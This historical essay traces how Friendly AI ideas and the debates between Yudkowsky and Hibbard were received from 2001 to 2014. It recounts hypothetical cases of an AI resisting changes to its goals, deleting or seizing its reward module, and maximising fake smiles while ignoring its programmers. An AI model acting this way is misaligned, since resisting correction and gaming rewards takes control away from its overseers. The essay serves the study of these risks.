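# How textbooks, academics and science writers received Friendly AI, 2001–2014

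## What Friendly AI meant and which texts outsiders could read

Friendly AI is a superintelligent artificial intelligence designed so that its goals reliably benefit people. A superintelligence, in this literature, is an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The term Friendly AI also covers the study of how to build such a system. The capital F distinguishes the technical sense from ordinary friendliness, such as good manners. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, launched the idea in 2001 through the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit he had co-founded in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

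Between 2001 and 2014, Friendly AI spread from futurist mailing lists and websites into a news report, the leading AI textbook, work on the ethics of machines, philosophy journals, a law review, a political quarterly and popular science. The people who wrote about it had read different texts, which differ on important points. To compare their accounts, it helps to ask which Friendly AI text each writer had read, how they defined the term, how seriously they took the idea, and what they stressed, left out or got wrong. Proponents of Friendly AI also wrote some of the academic pieces about it, and a proponent's chapter in an academic book is not evidence that outsiders accepted the idea.

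### Four basic concepts

The worry behind Friendly AI starts with the *intelligence explosion*. As Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, then find further improvements and quickly surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky's version begins with a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself. In a "hard takeoff", the program reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours.

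Authors use *singularity* more loosely. Some mean Good's intelligence explosion, while others mean any future point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and prediction fails. This ambiguity affected how people judged Friendly AI, because a reader who found talk of the singularity absurd could easily dismiss the safety problem too.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. For each available action, an ideal agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. The numbers can be assigned in any way, so a function that counts paperclips is as mathematically valid as one that tracks human happiness.

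*Machine ethics* is the academic field that studies how to make machines take moral considerations into account when they act. It overlaps with Friendly AI but also covers machines with modest abilities, whereas Yudkowsky wrote about systems that might become far more capable than their makers.

### The definition of 2001 and three claims that go with it

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition describes outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly and implies no particular mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. It does not specify what counts as a benefit. Yudkowsky's quick summary for human listeners included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion,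 and stupidity", but he warned that such a phrase would make no sense to a young AI.

Three claims go with this definition, and readers often ran them together.

*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a popular introduction, argues that a powerful AI is not benevolent by default. Human kindness depends on complicated machinery that natural selection took millions of years to build, and such machinery will not appear in source code unprompted. The same is true of human malice, so the argument also counts against the film robot that resents its makers and rises against them. The remaining concern is a machine that pursues some goal and takes no account of people. *Creating Friendly AI* gives the example of an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and converts the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky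 drew a hopeful lesson from this example. He reasoned that everyone who hears it knows at once that the outcome is unfriendly, so people already have the relevant knowledge, and an AI that fully understood it might need no crude safeguards.

Friendly AI also requires benevolence to be part of the AI's own goals. In fiction, engineers usually force a hostile machine to obey, and the plot begins when that control fails. The engineers of a Friendly AI would instead design its nature to be benevolent. On this view, adding many safeguards protects against hostility that nobody has built in. *What is Friendly AI?* argues that the safeguards would come too late anyway: "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

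A second reason Yudkowsky distrusted restraints was that any restraint relying on the AI's limited intelligence or false beliefs would fail once the AI had grown. He therefore told designers to assume that they could not hold an AI by force. He called this assumption "conservative" in the sense used by a toll bridge's engineers, who plan for ten times the expected traffic, rather than by its financiers, who plan for half. This reasoning depends heavily on the intelligence explosion. Anyone who expects slow progress and time to pull the plug on a faulty first version has much less reason to give up on restraints, but Yudkowsky listed both among the things a designer must not count on. He also thought an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, so the assumption he presented as a safety margin matched his forecast.

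The last claim is that the design of the goal system matters more than any list of good acts. Yudkowsky divided the work into *content* (getting a particular decision right), *acquisition* (building an AI that can learn what is right) and *structure* (building an AI that wants to learn it). Of the three, he considered only structure unique to Friendly AI, and he denied that the field consisted of drawing up "endless lists of proscriptions". He argued that programmers will almost certainly make mistakes about morality, which an AI with a sound structure can repair but one that merely follows a list cannot.

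*What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of an AI in a car factory whose one absolute top-level goal is to paint cars green. The managers decide that they want red cars instead. The AI predicts that if the programmers change its goal, it will paint cars red, which is a worse outcome by its current goal, so it resists the change without any hostility. The article proposes making top-level goals probabilistic, so that the AI treats its goal as an estimate from fallible programmers and their correction as new information, much as an AI that has learned "the sky is blue" should revise its belief when somebody mentions the night. Yudkowsky (2004) put the problem in standard terms in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, writing that a self-modifying agent that maximises expected utility under a constant utility function will not let anyone tamper with that function. The problem is easier to demonstrate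 than the solution. Nobody had built such a goal system, and the 2001 article qualified its estimate that building one would take relatively little effort with the words "we currently think".

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone who wants to keep a superintelligence in a sealed computer agrees that it will not be benevolent by default, but relies on restraining it. Someone who wants every robot to follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the rules from his fiction that forbid robots to harm people, may build the rules into the machine but still relies on a short list. An account that presents Friendly AI as either of these proposals conveys only the first claim.

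### The texts of 2001

Yudkowsky interrupted work on a longer paper, "Coding a Transhuman AI", to write *Creating Friendly AI*, which he expected to be a small companion piece. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, a mailing-list message of 18 April, Yudkowsky (2001) reported that after eight months the companion was 740 kilobytes long, compared with 360 for everything else in the paper. He opened a draft to comments from "the academic and futurist communities" and said that this was not yet the official launch. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June 2001.

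Yudkowsky called the finished work "near-book-length", and the Singularity Institute's later typeset edition runs to more than 270 pages, about sixty of which are a list of frequently asked questions and a glossary. The Institute published the work online itself, so no journal referee or outside publisher had approved it. It opened with endorsements from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and from K. Eric Drexler, who wrote a well-known book on nanotechnology. A companion text, the Guidelines on Friendly AI, gave the Institute's recommendations to developers, including design features that projects might soon need. The main document also had a part on policy, where the headings mark regulation and "relinquishment" (deciding not to develop the technology) with a minus sign and selective support with a plus.

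Most of the document is hard for an outsider to read. Yudkowsky invented much of his vocabulary, including "external reference semantics" for an AI's ability to regard its own goals as possibly wrong, and "causal validity semantics" for its understanding that those goals came from people who can make mistakes. Three years later he admitted that he had known the mathematics but not the standard names, and had made up "silly names" of his own. He added that his younger self had been "not even close" to getting the theory right.

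Most readers would have found the popular introduction, *What is Friendly AI?*, easier. It appeared on 3 May 2001 on KurzweilAI.net, the website of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, about six weeks before the official launch of the long document. It is a few thousand words long, confident in tone, and shows no sign of academic review. *What is Friendly AI?* claims that making an AI Friendly would take a small fraction of the effort needed to make an AI at all. It also repeats the Institute's belief that true AI could arrive within ten years, while conceding that this was not a conservative estimate. It says very little about what a Friendly AI would do for people, beyond a passing reference to "volition-based Friendliness".

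The long document explains volition-based Friendliness, which lets individuals decide what is good for themselves. The AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, should try to prevent or relieve them where it finds them, and should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. On this model, death is wrong only to the extent that somebody does not want to die. Yudkowsky adopted the model as a working assumption and stressed that such content was a very small part of the design. He also described an extreme application, the "Sysop Scenario", in which a superintelligence acts as an operating system for all the matter in human space and makes it physically impossible to harm anyone without their permission. He called the scenario a side issue, though it is the most memorable image in the document.

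### From volition to extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, dated May 2004, replaced the volition-based model. The Singularity Institute again published it without outside review, and the later typeset edition is more than thirty pages long. Yudkowsky explained the new idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who fulfils requests literally will give him box A. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B, because he would have asked for it had he known where the diamond was.

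The proposal extends this reasoning from one man's mistake about a box to all of humanity. An AI should estimate what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", had the characters we would like to have, and had matured for longer in one another's company. It should act only where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky introduced three rough measures for the estimate. *Spread* is how unpredictable a wish is, *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as he or she is today. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of wishes as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. If the estimate becomes too chaotic, the young AI should stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

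The largest change from 2001 is the move from the individual to humanity as a whole as the starting point. Yudkowsky wrote that he used to be a libertarian who ruled out even the slightest interference without consent, and that he was no longer sure. He argued for starting with the collective because a collective process can later decide to leave everything to individuals, whereas a process built on individuals cannot rewrite the rules by which they affect one another, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. He acknowledged that if only a fifth of humanity turned out to care about fairness, the rest might vote to disenfranchise them, and he called this "a real possibility" under his scheme. His only remedy was a "Last Judge", a person with an off switch who could look at the predicted outcome and refuse it. He thought that writing a bill of rights into the AI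 in advance would amount to the programmers taking over the world.

The essay also sharpened the case against lists of rules. Suppose that a utility function describes what people care about and that it is a sum of many parts:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Ten commandments at best give the AI rough copies of the first ten of the 245 parts. It will then ignore the other 235 and might, for instance, keep people safe at the cost of their liberty. The number 245 is only an illustration, and Yudkowsky granted that human psychology does not use utility functions. The argument requires only that people care about many more things than anyone would think to write down.

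The essay was easy to misreport because it covers only the definition of Friendliness and leaves out the technical side. Yudkowsky ranked choosing "something nice to do with the AI" second in difficulty among three tasks. The one he called "the hard part" was designing a goal that does not automatically wipe out the species. He found arguments about the outcome so distracting that he charged ten dollars, payable to the Singularity Institute, for forty-eight hours of speculation on the SL4 mailing list. An author who treats coherent extrapolated volition as the whole of Friendly AI therefore describes only the part that Yudkowsky least wanted to discuss.

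The essay was also provisional. In one passage, Yudkowsky called it "already obsolete" because he had been confusing two things, a first process for finding out what humanity wants and a pleasant world to live in afterwards. LessWrong Wiki's entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* slightly overstates this when it reports that he considered the idea obsolete almost at once. In the introduction he judged the text "not too far from the mark", and he chiefly revised the status of his rules about agreement and influence. Still, he allowed that he might scrap the whole proposal in 2005, so an outsider who later cited it as the Singularity Institute's settled plan gave it more authority than he had.

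### The 2008 chapter

The text that academics could cite most comfortably was Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (pages 308 to 345), which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. Yudkowsky (2006) had announced a draft two years earlier in *Two draft papers*, a mailing-list message of 4 June. He called it "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked that links to *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) point to it instead. Anyone who relied on the 2001 document after that date was using a text that Yudkowsky had replaced. Yudkowsky (2008) also offered the chapter free on his website, under a licence that let anyone copy the unaltered text.

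The chapter appeared in an Oxford volume with two academic editors, a considerably more authoritative venue than a web page. Both editors commented on it, as did Goertzel, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, whose proposal to train machines on smiling faces the chapter criticises. This was not anonymous refereeing by AI researchers, and the chapter is a proponent's statement of his own case. In the August 2006 draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he had found no major works on the subject to cite.

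The chapter also differs in emphasis from the 2001 document, which was mostly a design. It opens with the ways people misjudge minds unlike their own. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds on which humans fill one tiny circle, and said two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He cited an experiment by Barrett and Keil in which people retold stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered the whole earth. They tended to describe it as if it had human limits. The experiment supports his point about human bias, but it cannot show what a real AI would do.

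He then described how a catastrophe could happen without anyone intending it. Researchers accumulate working algorithms without understanding how the combined system works, and they believe that the result will be friendly. He wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, as long as the builders know that they don't know. This restates the 2001 claim about default benevolence in a way that readers could follow without knowing about goal architectures. Academic readers saw the same opening sentences again in 2012, at the start of *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*.

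## The Wired report of April 2001

On 19 April 2001, the day after Yudkowsky first circulated *Creating Friendly AI*, the news site Wired News published *Making HAL Your Pal*, an article by Declan McCullagh (2001) about Yudkowsky and his idea. The title refers to the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yudkowsky's draft ran to about 210 printed pages, and McCullagh did not say how much of it he had read. His quotations came from Yudkowsky's remarks to him, mailing-list posts and other essays, and he attributed none of them to the draft.

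Three of the article's 37 short paragraphs explain Friendly AI. McCullagh wrote that a sufficiently smart computer with the means to harm people, perhaps through nanotechnology, might decide that it did not need them or want them around. One solution was to build unconditional "friendliness" into the machine "as surely as our genes are coded into us". He then quoted Yudkowsky's boast that any damn fool could design an AI that is friendly if nothing goes wrong, whereas this one should in theory be friendly if everything does. The explanation is fair but limited, and it places the benevolence inside the machine. However, a machine that does not "want us around" sounds as if it dislikes people, whereas Yudkowsky worried about machines that take no account of them. McCullagh also wrote "friendly AI" in lower case until near the end, so readers had little sign that it was a technical term.

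About a dozen paragraphs are about Yudkowsky himself. They report that he was 21, had skipped high school and college, called himself a genius, and had found his vocation at age 11 on page 47 of a Vernor Vinge novel. He had once estimated a 5 per cent chance that a researcher's new program was about to set off the singularity. The article ends with his statement that he could save the world because "I'm the only one who can make the effort".

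Another four paragraphs deal with the singularity, which McCullagh defined as a point when progress accelerates so dramatically that prediction becomes futile. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined it simply as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The difference matters because Friendly AI is a proposal about what goals such an intelligence should have, and a general acceleration of progress has no goals to design. McCullagh correctly called Yudkowsky an activist who was trying to hasten the singularity, but did not explain why someone who feared extinction by machine would want to hurry.

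### The two academic reactions

Yudkowsky told McCullagh that he hoped AI researchers, and perhaps cognitive scientists, would send comments that could improve the document. McCullagh reported that academics did not seem interested. An unnamed "well-known researcher" responded: "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code."

The researcher gives no argument for this verdict, and nobody can judge how much an anonymous verdict should count. Demanding code is reasonable when somebody claims to have a design that works, and Yudkowsky invited the demand by telling McCullagh that the Institute had something "pretty near the code level" that any fairly advanced AI project could readily implement. But the demand is a poor answer to the claim that a powerful AI will not be benevolent by default, because the only code that could settle that claim is the dangerous AI itself.

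Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, said he was "not concerned at all" about whether AI would be friendly. He said researchers faced such enormous challenges in making a system even reasonably intelligent that friendliness would be "relatively easy to solve."

The low estimate in *What is Friendly AI?* two weeks later suggests that Yudkowsky largely agreed with Halevy about the relative difficulty. They disagreed about timing. Halevy's lack of concern makes sense only if people will have time to deal with a machine's goals after it becomes intelligent, and if the people who can build it will understand it well enough to direct it.

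Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, addresses both points, though it does not mention Halevy. On the first, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could far surpass human intelligence very quickly, because it could rewrite itself, add hardware and run on transistors that switch much faster than neurons fire. There might then be no time to correct its goals. On the second, he expected computing power to grow until a lone hacker could build an AI in a basement, and eventually until one could arise by accident. Its makers might then understand very little about it. But he partly conceded this point when arguing against regulation, writing that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the people most likely to handle the problems of Friendly AI.

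Yudkowsky also thought that waiting was itself dangerous, a reason for his hurry that McCullagh's article left out. The document lists military nanotechnology and biological warfare among the threats that might arrive first, and he wanted a Friendly AI to exist before other powerful technologies did.

All of this depends on forecasts that nobody could test in 2001. McCullagh's article includes a better answer to Halevy, ten paragraphs after Halevy's comment. Yudkowsky told McCullagh that if AI was still 50 years away, then "we have 50 years to plan in advance about friendly AI". That argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff or an early date. Halevy could have replied that plans are of little use before anyone knows what the machines will look like, and Yudkowsky's admission three years later that he had not come close to the right theory lends that reply some support. Halevy's point is therefore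 a stronger objection to the 2001 design than to working on the problem early.

### The comparison with Asimov's laws

McCullagh introduced Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics by remarking that rules to keep smart computers within human-approved limits were nothing new. He listed the laws, then cited a 1993 essay by Roger Clarke, a fellow at the Australian National University, on how they applied to information technology. Clarke had concluded that existing codes of ethics needed re-examination. "Yudkowsky takes it a step further," McCullagh continued, and quoted a prediction that AI would at first run on symmetric-multiprocessing hardware, computers in which several processors share one memory. The prediction has nothing to do with laws or ethics, and McCullagh never explained what the further step was.

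Yudkowsky did not regard Friendly AI as an extension of Asimov's approach. In the glossary of version 1.0 he called the laws "a blatantly anthropomorphic literary device, nothing more". He objected to more than the shortness of the list. If programmers force a rule on an AI whose other goals make the rule look like a mistake, he argued, they must add an inhibition to stop the AI removing the rule, and another to protect the first inhibition. Any new line of thought might lead the AI around these barriers, so the programmers must block new lines of thought as well. Eventually they would prefer a stupid machine to a clever one. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp".

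His alternative was an AI that could change its goals but would see no reason to make them worse. He compared it with Gandhi, who was free to choose evil but did not want to because he cared about people. The comparison makes the aim clear and shows how far McCullagh's talk of limits was from it, but an engineer could not learn from it how to produce such a character in a machine.

McCullagh was more accurate when he reported that Yudkowsky wanted the Institute's guidelines to become the equivalent of those issued the year before by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation chaired by Drexler. The Foresight guidelines recommended, among other things, that only companies that accepted the rules should receive the hardware. Yudkowsky wanted similar recognition but opposed legal enforcement. He pointed out in version 1.0 that an inspector can check whether a self-replicating device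 encrypts its blueprint, as the Foresight guidelines recommend, but cannot similarly check whether programmers avoided rationalising when they told an AI what was right. He expected legislators to settle for "nonoverridable Asimov Laws", because these would sound plausible and be among the few requirements that anyone could enforce.

### Allegiance to the singularity

McCullagh took the quotation most likely to alarm readers from an essay he neither named nor dated. "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity," Yudkowsky had written. Yudkowsky did not know whether singularities upgrade mortal races or "disassemble us for spare atoms", but if it came down to "Us or Them", he was with Them. McCullagh introduced these lines with "he writes", presenting them as a current opinion.

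The passage's exact source is uncertain, but it closely resembles what Yudkowsky was writing in the late 1990s. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), a message announcing an essay, he offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he reduced humanity's prospects to three questions: whether superintelligences would need our atoms, whether they would value us, and, if they did, whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed the atoms and did not value us, he wrote, "we're dead". He said he did not have "the vaguest idea" of the answers.

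His loyalty to the machines made more sense in 1998 because of what he then believed about morality. He held that moral questions have true answers and that a superintelligence would discard any goal it could not justify, including those its programmers had imposed. He thought there was an 85 per cent probability that this would become certain at some level of intelligence, at least for AIs that humans could design. He allowed a slight chance that a superintelligence might keep arbitrary goals people gave it, but warned that the idea was "incredibly dangerous and must not be tried". On this view, a machine that destroyed humanity might be acting on a moral truth that humans had missed.

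The quotation misrepresents *Creating Friendly AI*, the document McCullagh was reporting on. In its list of frequently asked questions, Yudkowsky responds to the question of whether AIs will put their own goals before humanity's by asking, "Where would these goals come from?" The designers have to supply the starting point. He describes the stakes as "the future of humanity" and gives an AI that starts killing people as his plainest example of failure. The AI may outgrow its programmers' philosophy, but even his "truly perfect" version, which would correct all its makers' moral mistakes, does not kill off humans.

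The article was less out of date about Yudkowsky himself than about his new document. He revised *The Singularitarian Principles* on 19 April 2001, the day the article appeared. He wrote there that supporters of the singularity were not humanity's opponents, although some of them had "other allegiances". He still considered it possible that superintelligences which broke people up for their atoms would be right to do so, and that people would agree if they understood the issues. He added that the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". McCullagh had found a real tension in Yudkowsky's thinking, but his readers could not tell from the article that Yudkowsky had sided with humanity in the new document.

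### Yudkowsky's response

Yudkowsky emailed McCullagh about eight hours after the article went online. With his permission, McCullagh published parts of the email on Politech, his mailing list about politics and technology. In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky (2001) praised the article's title and summary but complained that there was "too much about me" and too little about Friendly AI. He wanted people to judge his current work, and said he did not use his high SAT score from age eleven as a credential. McCullagh had reported the score as 1410 and compared it with the averages at Stanford and MIT without mentioning Yudkowsky's age, which made a child's result look merely respectable.

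Yudkowsky did not object to the unnamed researcher's insult, but he wished the report had included one specific idea that might make a cognitive scientist curious, such as probabilistic supergoals, the top-level goals that an AI treats as uncertain estimates. He wrote that even one sentence would have helped, and suggested "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do". The complaint is fair, given how little space McCullagh gave the idea. Yudkowsky partly blamed his own inexperience with reporters and drafted a better version of his "damn fool" line: any damn fool can design a system that works if nothing goes wrong, and "That's why Friendly AI is 740K long". In this version he no longer promised an AI that would survive every failure. He used the line again in version 1.0, with the length updated to 820K.

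The remark about running code annoyed him more. He wrote that the Institute said openly that it had no code and was begging for money to start writing some. He did not see how anybody would know the project deserved funding if it published nothing in the meantime. He also took no comfort in hostility. Cranks like to point out that people mocked Einstein, he noted, and a distinguished scientist's scorn "neither proves nor disproves" a controversial theory.

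People who knew Yudkowsky's work well were asking for code too. Eugene Leitl, who forwarded the article to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, sided with the unnamed researcher and added that nothing convinces better than "a killer demo". Adrian Tymes (2001), in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, agreed with Leitl and recalled that when he offered to help build part of the project, Yudkowsky asked him to wait. The scepticism in McCullagh's article was therefore more than professors' disdain for an outsider without a degree.

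In his answer to Tymes, Yudkowsky (2001) explained that he was the Institute's only full-time worker and was still too busy with Friendly AI to start on the programming. He also described his dealings with Webmind, whose chief technology officer, Goertzel, had taken Friendly AI seriously enough to ask him for a paper on how to make the company's existing program Friendly. By his own account, Yudkowsky delivered one, with diagrams, in about a week, but Webmind collapsed before anyone could try it. McCullagh's article had made his interest in Webmind look like a science fiction joke, quoting him asking whether anyone had tried telling the program, which its makers were thinking of shutting down, that it was about to die.

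The argument on the list continued on 24 April, when Matthew Gingell told Yudkowsky to go away and accomplish something, or get used to answering questions about his vision. Yudkowsky replied that he would gladly take questions about Friendly AI, because that vision "has now been written up".

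## Objections published by Bill Hibbard and other AI researchers

Halevy and the unnamed researcher each gave McCullagh a sentence or two. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, read the Singularity Institute's long documents, published a point-by-point critique and argued with Yudkowsky about it for years. He also made a rival proposal, which Yudkowsky attacked by saying it could lead to a galaxy filled with tiny smiling faces.

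### Machines that value human happiness

Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) is a three-page column in *Computer Graphics*, where he usually wrote about visualization. It describes his proposal and does not mention Friendly AI. Hibbard expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years, compared with Kurzweil's thirty, and traced his interest in the subject to a course he took in 1969.

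Like Yudkowsky, Hibbard rejected Asimov's laws. He argued that laws are always ambiguous and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to shape the machine's values using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values, with human happiness as a reward and unhappiness as a penalty. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness and treat those predictions as values too.

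Hibbard saw that a machine told to maximise average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he suggested a mother's love for each of her children as the model. He also wanted the machine to have no interests of its own. He expected voters to support a law requiring machines to be designed this way, as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

Hibbard agreed with Yudkowsky that a powerful machine will not be benevolent by default and that benevolence must be among its own goals. But Hibbard relied on the machine's makers choosing the right value at the start, while Yudkowsky wanted a machine that could discover that they had chosen badly.

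Yudkowsky pressed this point in a mailing-list message of December 2002. He described a machine that judges every action by how well the predicted result fits its current goals. Its reinforcement module changes those goals, which makes a future that fits the current ones less likely. Once the machine can edit itself, it will therefore delete the module to preserve its current goals. The car-painting AI resists a change of colour for the same reason. The argument is weaker against a machine that values future reward itself, which would want to keep the module but would also have a reason to seize control of it. Yudkowsky then asked how the design would recover if happiness turned out not to be what people wanted, and suggested that Hibbard read *Creating Friendly AI*.

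### The critique of May 2003

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard (2003) made four objections to *Creating Friendly AI* and the shorter Guidelines from the Singularity Institute (SIAI). He posted the critique on his university web page and two mailing lists on 9 May, without outside review, and Yudkowsky replied within a day.

Hibbard first criticized Yudkowsky for neglecting politics, which he called a fundamental error. Yudkowsky had relied on the brightest researchers to handle the problem, but Hibbard answered that they would not choose the AIs' goals. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers. Companies that owned them would want profit, and governments would want political or military power. An individual with a breakthrough might sell it or lose it to the state, as had happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. Hibbard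 argued that only a strong public movement, backed by a government agency that monitored AI projects, could make the owners protect everybody's interests.

Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who understood morality well enough to build it into a machine would hardly use that skill for something "so small and mean" as profit. Without that skill, people would fail to control the machine at all, so those fighting over an AI's values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He added that Hibbard's politics assumed a different kind of AI, one that improves gradually everywhere at once and whose morals a government inspector can read from the design.

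Hibbard protested that he had never called safe AI easy to build or to regulate, and noted that governments already inspect nuclear power stations. Two weeks later, he took up Goertzel's suggestion that much of the quarrel was about speed. He expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, long enough for a frightened public to demand action.

Yudkowsky's reply weakens the claim that the main question is whose values the machine gets, because that question matters only once someone can reliably install values. But it does not refute the case for regulation. In the same message, he agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, since people who did not understand intelligence might still produce it with "truly insane amounts of computing power". A limit on computing power would reduce that danger, and an inspector could enforce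 it without understanding the machine's morals.

Hibbard also objected that the Guidelines lacked clear standards. They told developers to build an AI that could correct its own top-level goals, but relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a company could interpret them however it liked. Yudkowsky answered, "Yes, I know." He said that a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information and computations it could perform, and that he did not have one. But he denied that better definitions would restrain an unwilling company, because nobody could force people to create Friendly AI if they opposed it. The objection holds as a criticism of the text, but Yudkowsky is probably right that clearer wording would not have given Hibbard the protection he wanted.

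Hibbard also complained that only a superintelligence could apply the definition of friendliness in *Creating Friendly AI*. The AI was supposed to separate human minds into "panhuman", "gaussian" and "personality" layers and converge on a form of altruism based on the first two, which would require it to know most of humanity very well. Hibbard asked what would guide the machine's learning until then. Yudkowsky thought that a young AI should not meddle in the real world at all, and that if it had to act, it might as well do what its programmers said. Hibbard agreed about limiting its powers but noted that the machine could hardly learn what people have in common without access to many of them. Yudkowsky conceded the main point when he wrote that the theory was unfinished until somebody specified how to teach the AI.

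Hibbard's last objection was that *Creating Friendly AI* relies on Bayesian reasoning, the method of revising probabilities as new evidence arrives, which he considered important but insufficient. In his view, intelligence starts with sensory experience and reinforcement, and reasoning develops because a learner must work out which of its earlier actions led to a later reward. Yudkowsky took Hibbard to be proposing a non-Bayesian form of reasoning, which he compared to a perpetual motion machine. He also claimed that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning.

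Hibbard had not said "non-Bayesian", and in his rejoinder he explained what he had meant. The Guidelines treat some abilities as special features of a Friendly AI, such as modelling the process that created it and judging whether that process went wrong. Hibbard thought that any sufficiently intelligent mind would do this anyway, and that one that didn't would be unintelligent rather than unsafe. An intelligent machine would probably learn how its makers had produced it and where they had made mistakes, but knowing about a mistake would not by itself motivate the machine to change its goals. Most of the two men's later arguments stemmed from this disagreement about how much good behaviour comes with intelligence.

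Hibbard (2005) returned to his objections in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, after reading *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He granted that the new theory no longer depended on the undefined words, but thought it still ignored politics and left the machine's early learning without values. He doubted that the Singularity Institute could beat Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense to true AI, and expected the government to take over the project if it did. He also found the new theory close to his own, because any intelligent machine predicts what people will want. But he stressed that his machine would keep interacting with people, while Yudkowsky's would compute their collective wishes in advance.

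One of Hibbard's new objections was weak. The Institute hoped to prove mathematically that an AI's goal would survive its self-improvement. Hibbard cited Gödel's theorem, which shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. But the theorem does not rule out proving a particular property of a particular program.

### From a draft law to smiling faces

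The smiling faces example came from the dispute about regulation. In May 2003, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name a single regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would make the singularity safer. He said that no advocate of regulation had yet met the challenge.

Hibbard's draft of 29 May required any device that learns and can perform at least N operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. He guessed N might be about 10^15 and suggested exemptions for harmless uses. Experts on human behaviour would train the program that recognises happiness in faces, voices and body language. In the strict version, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build such machines, and chips would stop working in large clusters that lacked an inspection certificate. The milder version would allow licensed private projects, with inspectors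 embedded in their design teams.

Yudkowsky ignored the enforcement plan and attacked the definition of happiness. He wrote that a drug that produced euphoria would satisfy it, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and that the machine would seem to work until it was strong enough to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would develop a rich model of happiness that included family, food, freedom and meaningful work. He gave the example that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value for him, but it had never made him think of "replacing her with a doll and a tape recording".

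That is how a human husband thinks, and Hibbard assumed a machine would elaborate its simple starting value in the same way. Yudkowsky's objection also weakened the case for the draft law, because if the prescribed value were faulty, the law would require every large project to repeat the fault.

The mannequins became smiling faces in the 2008 chapter, which quoted the hard-wiring passage from Hibbard's column as an example of technical failure. Yudkowsky developed the case most fully in a blog post of the same year, Yudkowsky (2008), *Magical Categories*. It runs as follows:

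1. Programmers give a learning program examples labelled as smiles, and others, such as frowns, cats and boats, labelled as not smiles.
2. The program finds a rule that separates the two groups, and the programmers make that rule the AI's source of reward.
3. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well.
4. The AI becomes superintelligent and acquires its own nanotechnology. It can now make microscopic objects that the rule also counts as smiles.
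5. Such objects need very little matter, so filling the galaxy with them brings far more reward than making people happy. If the programmers frown, their frowns count for almost nothing in the total.

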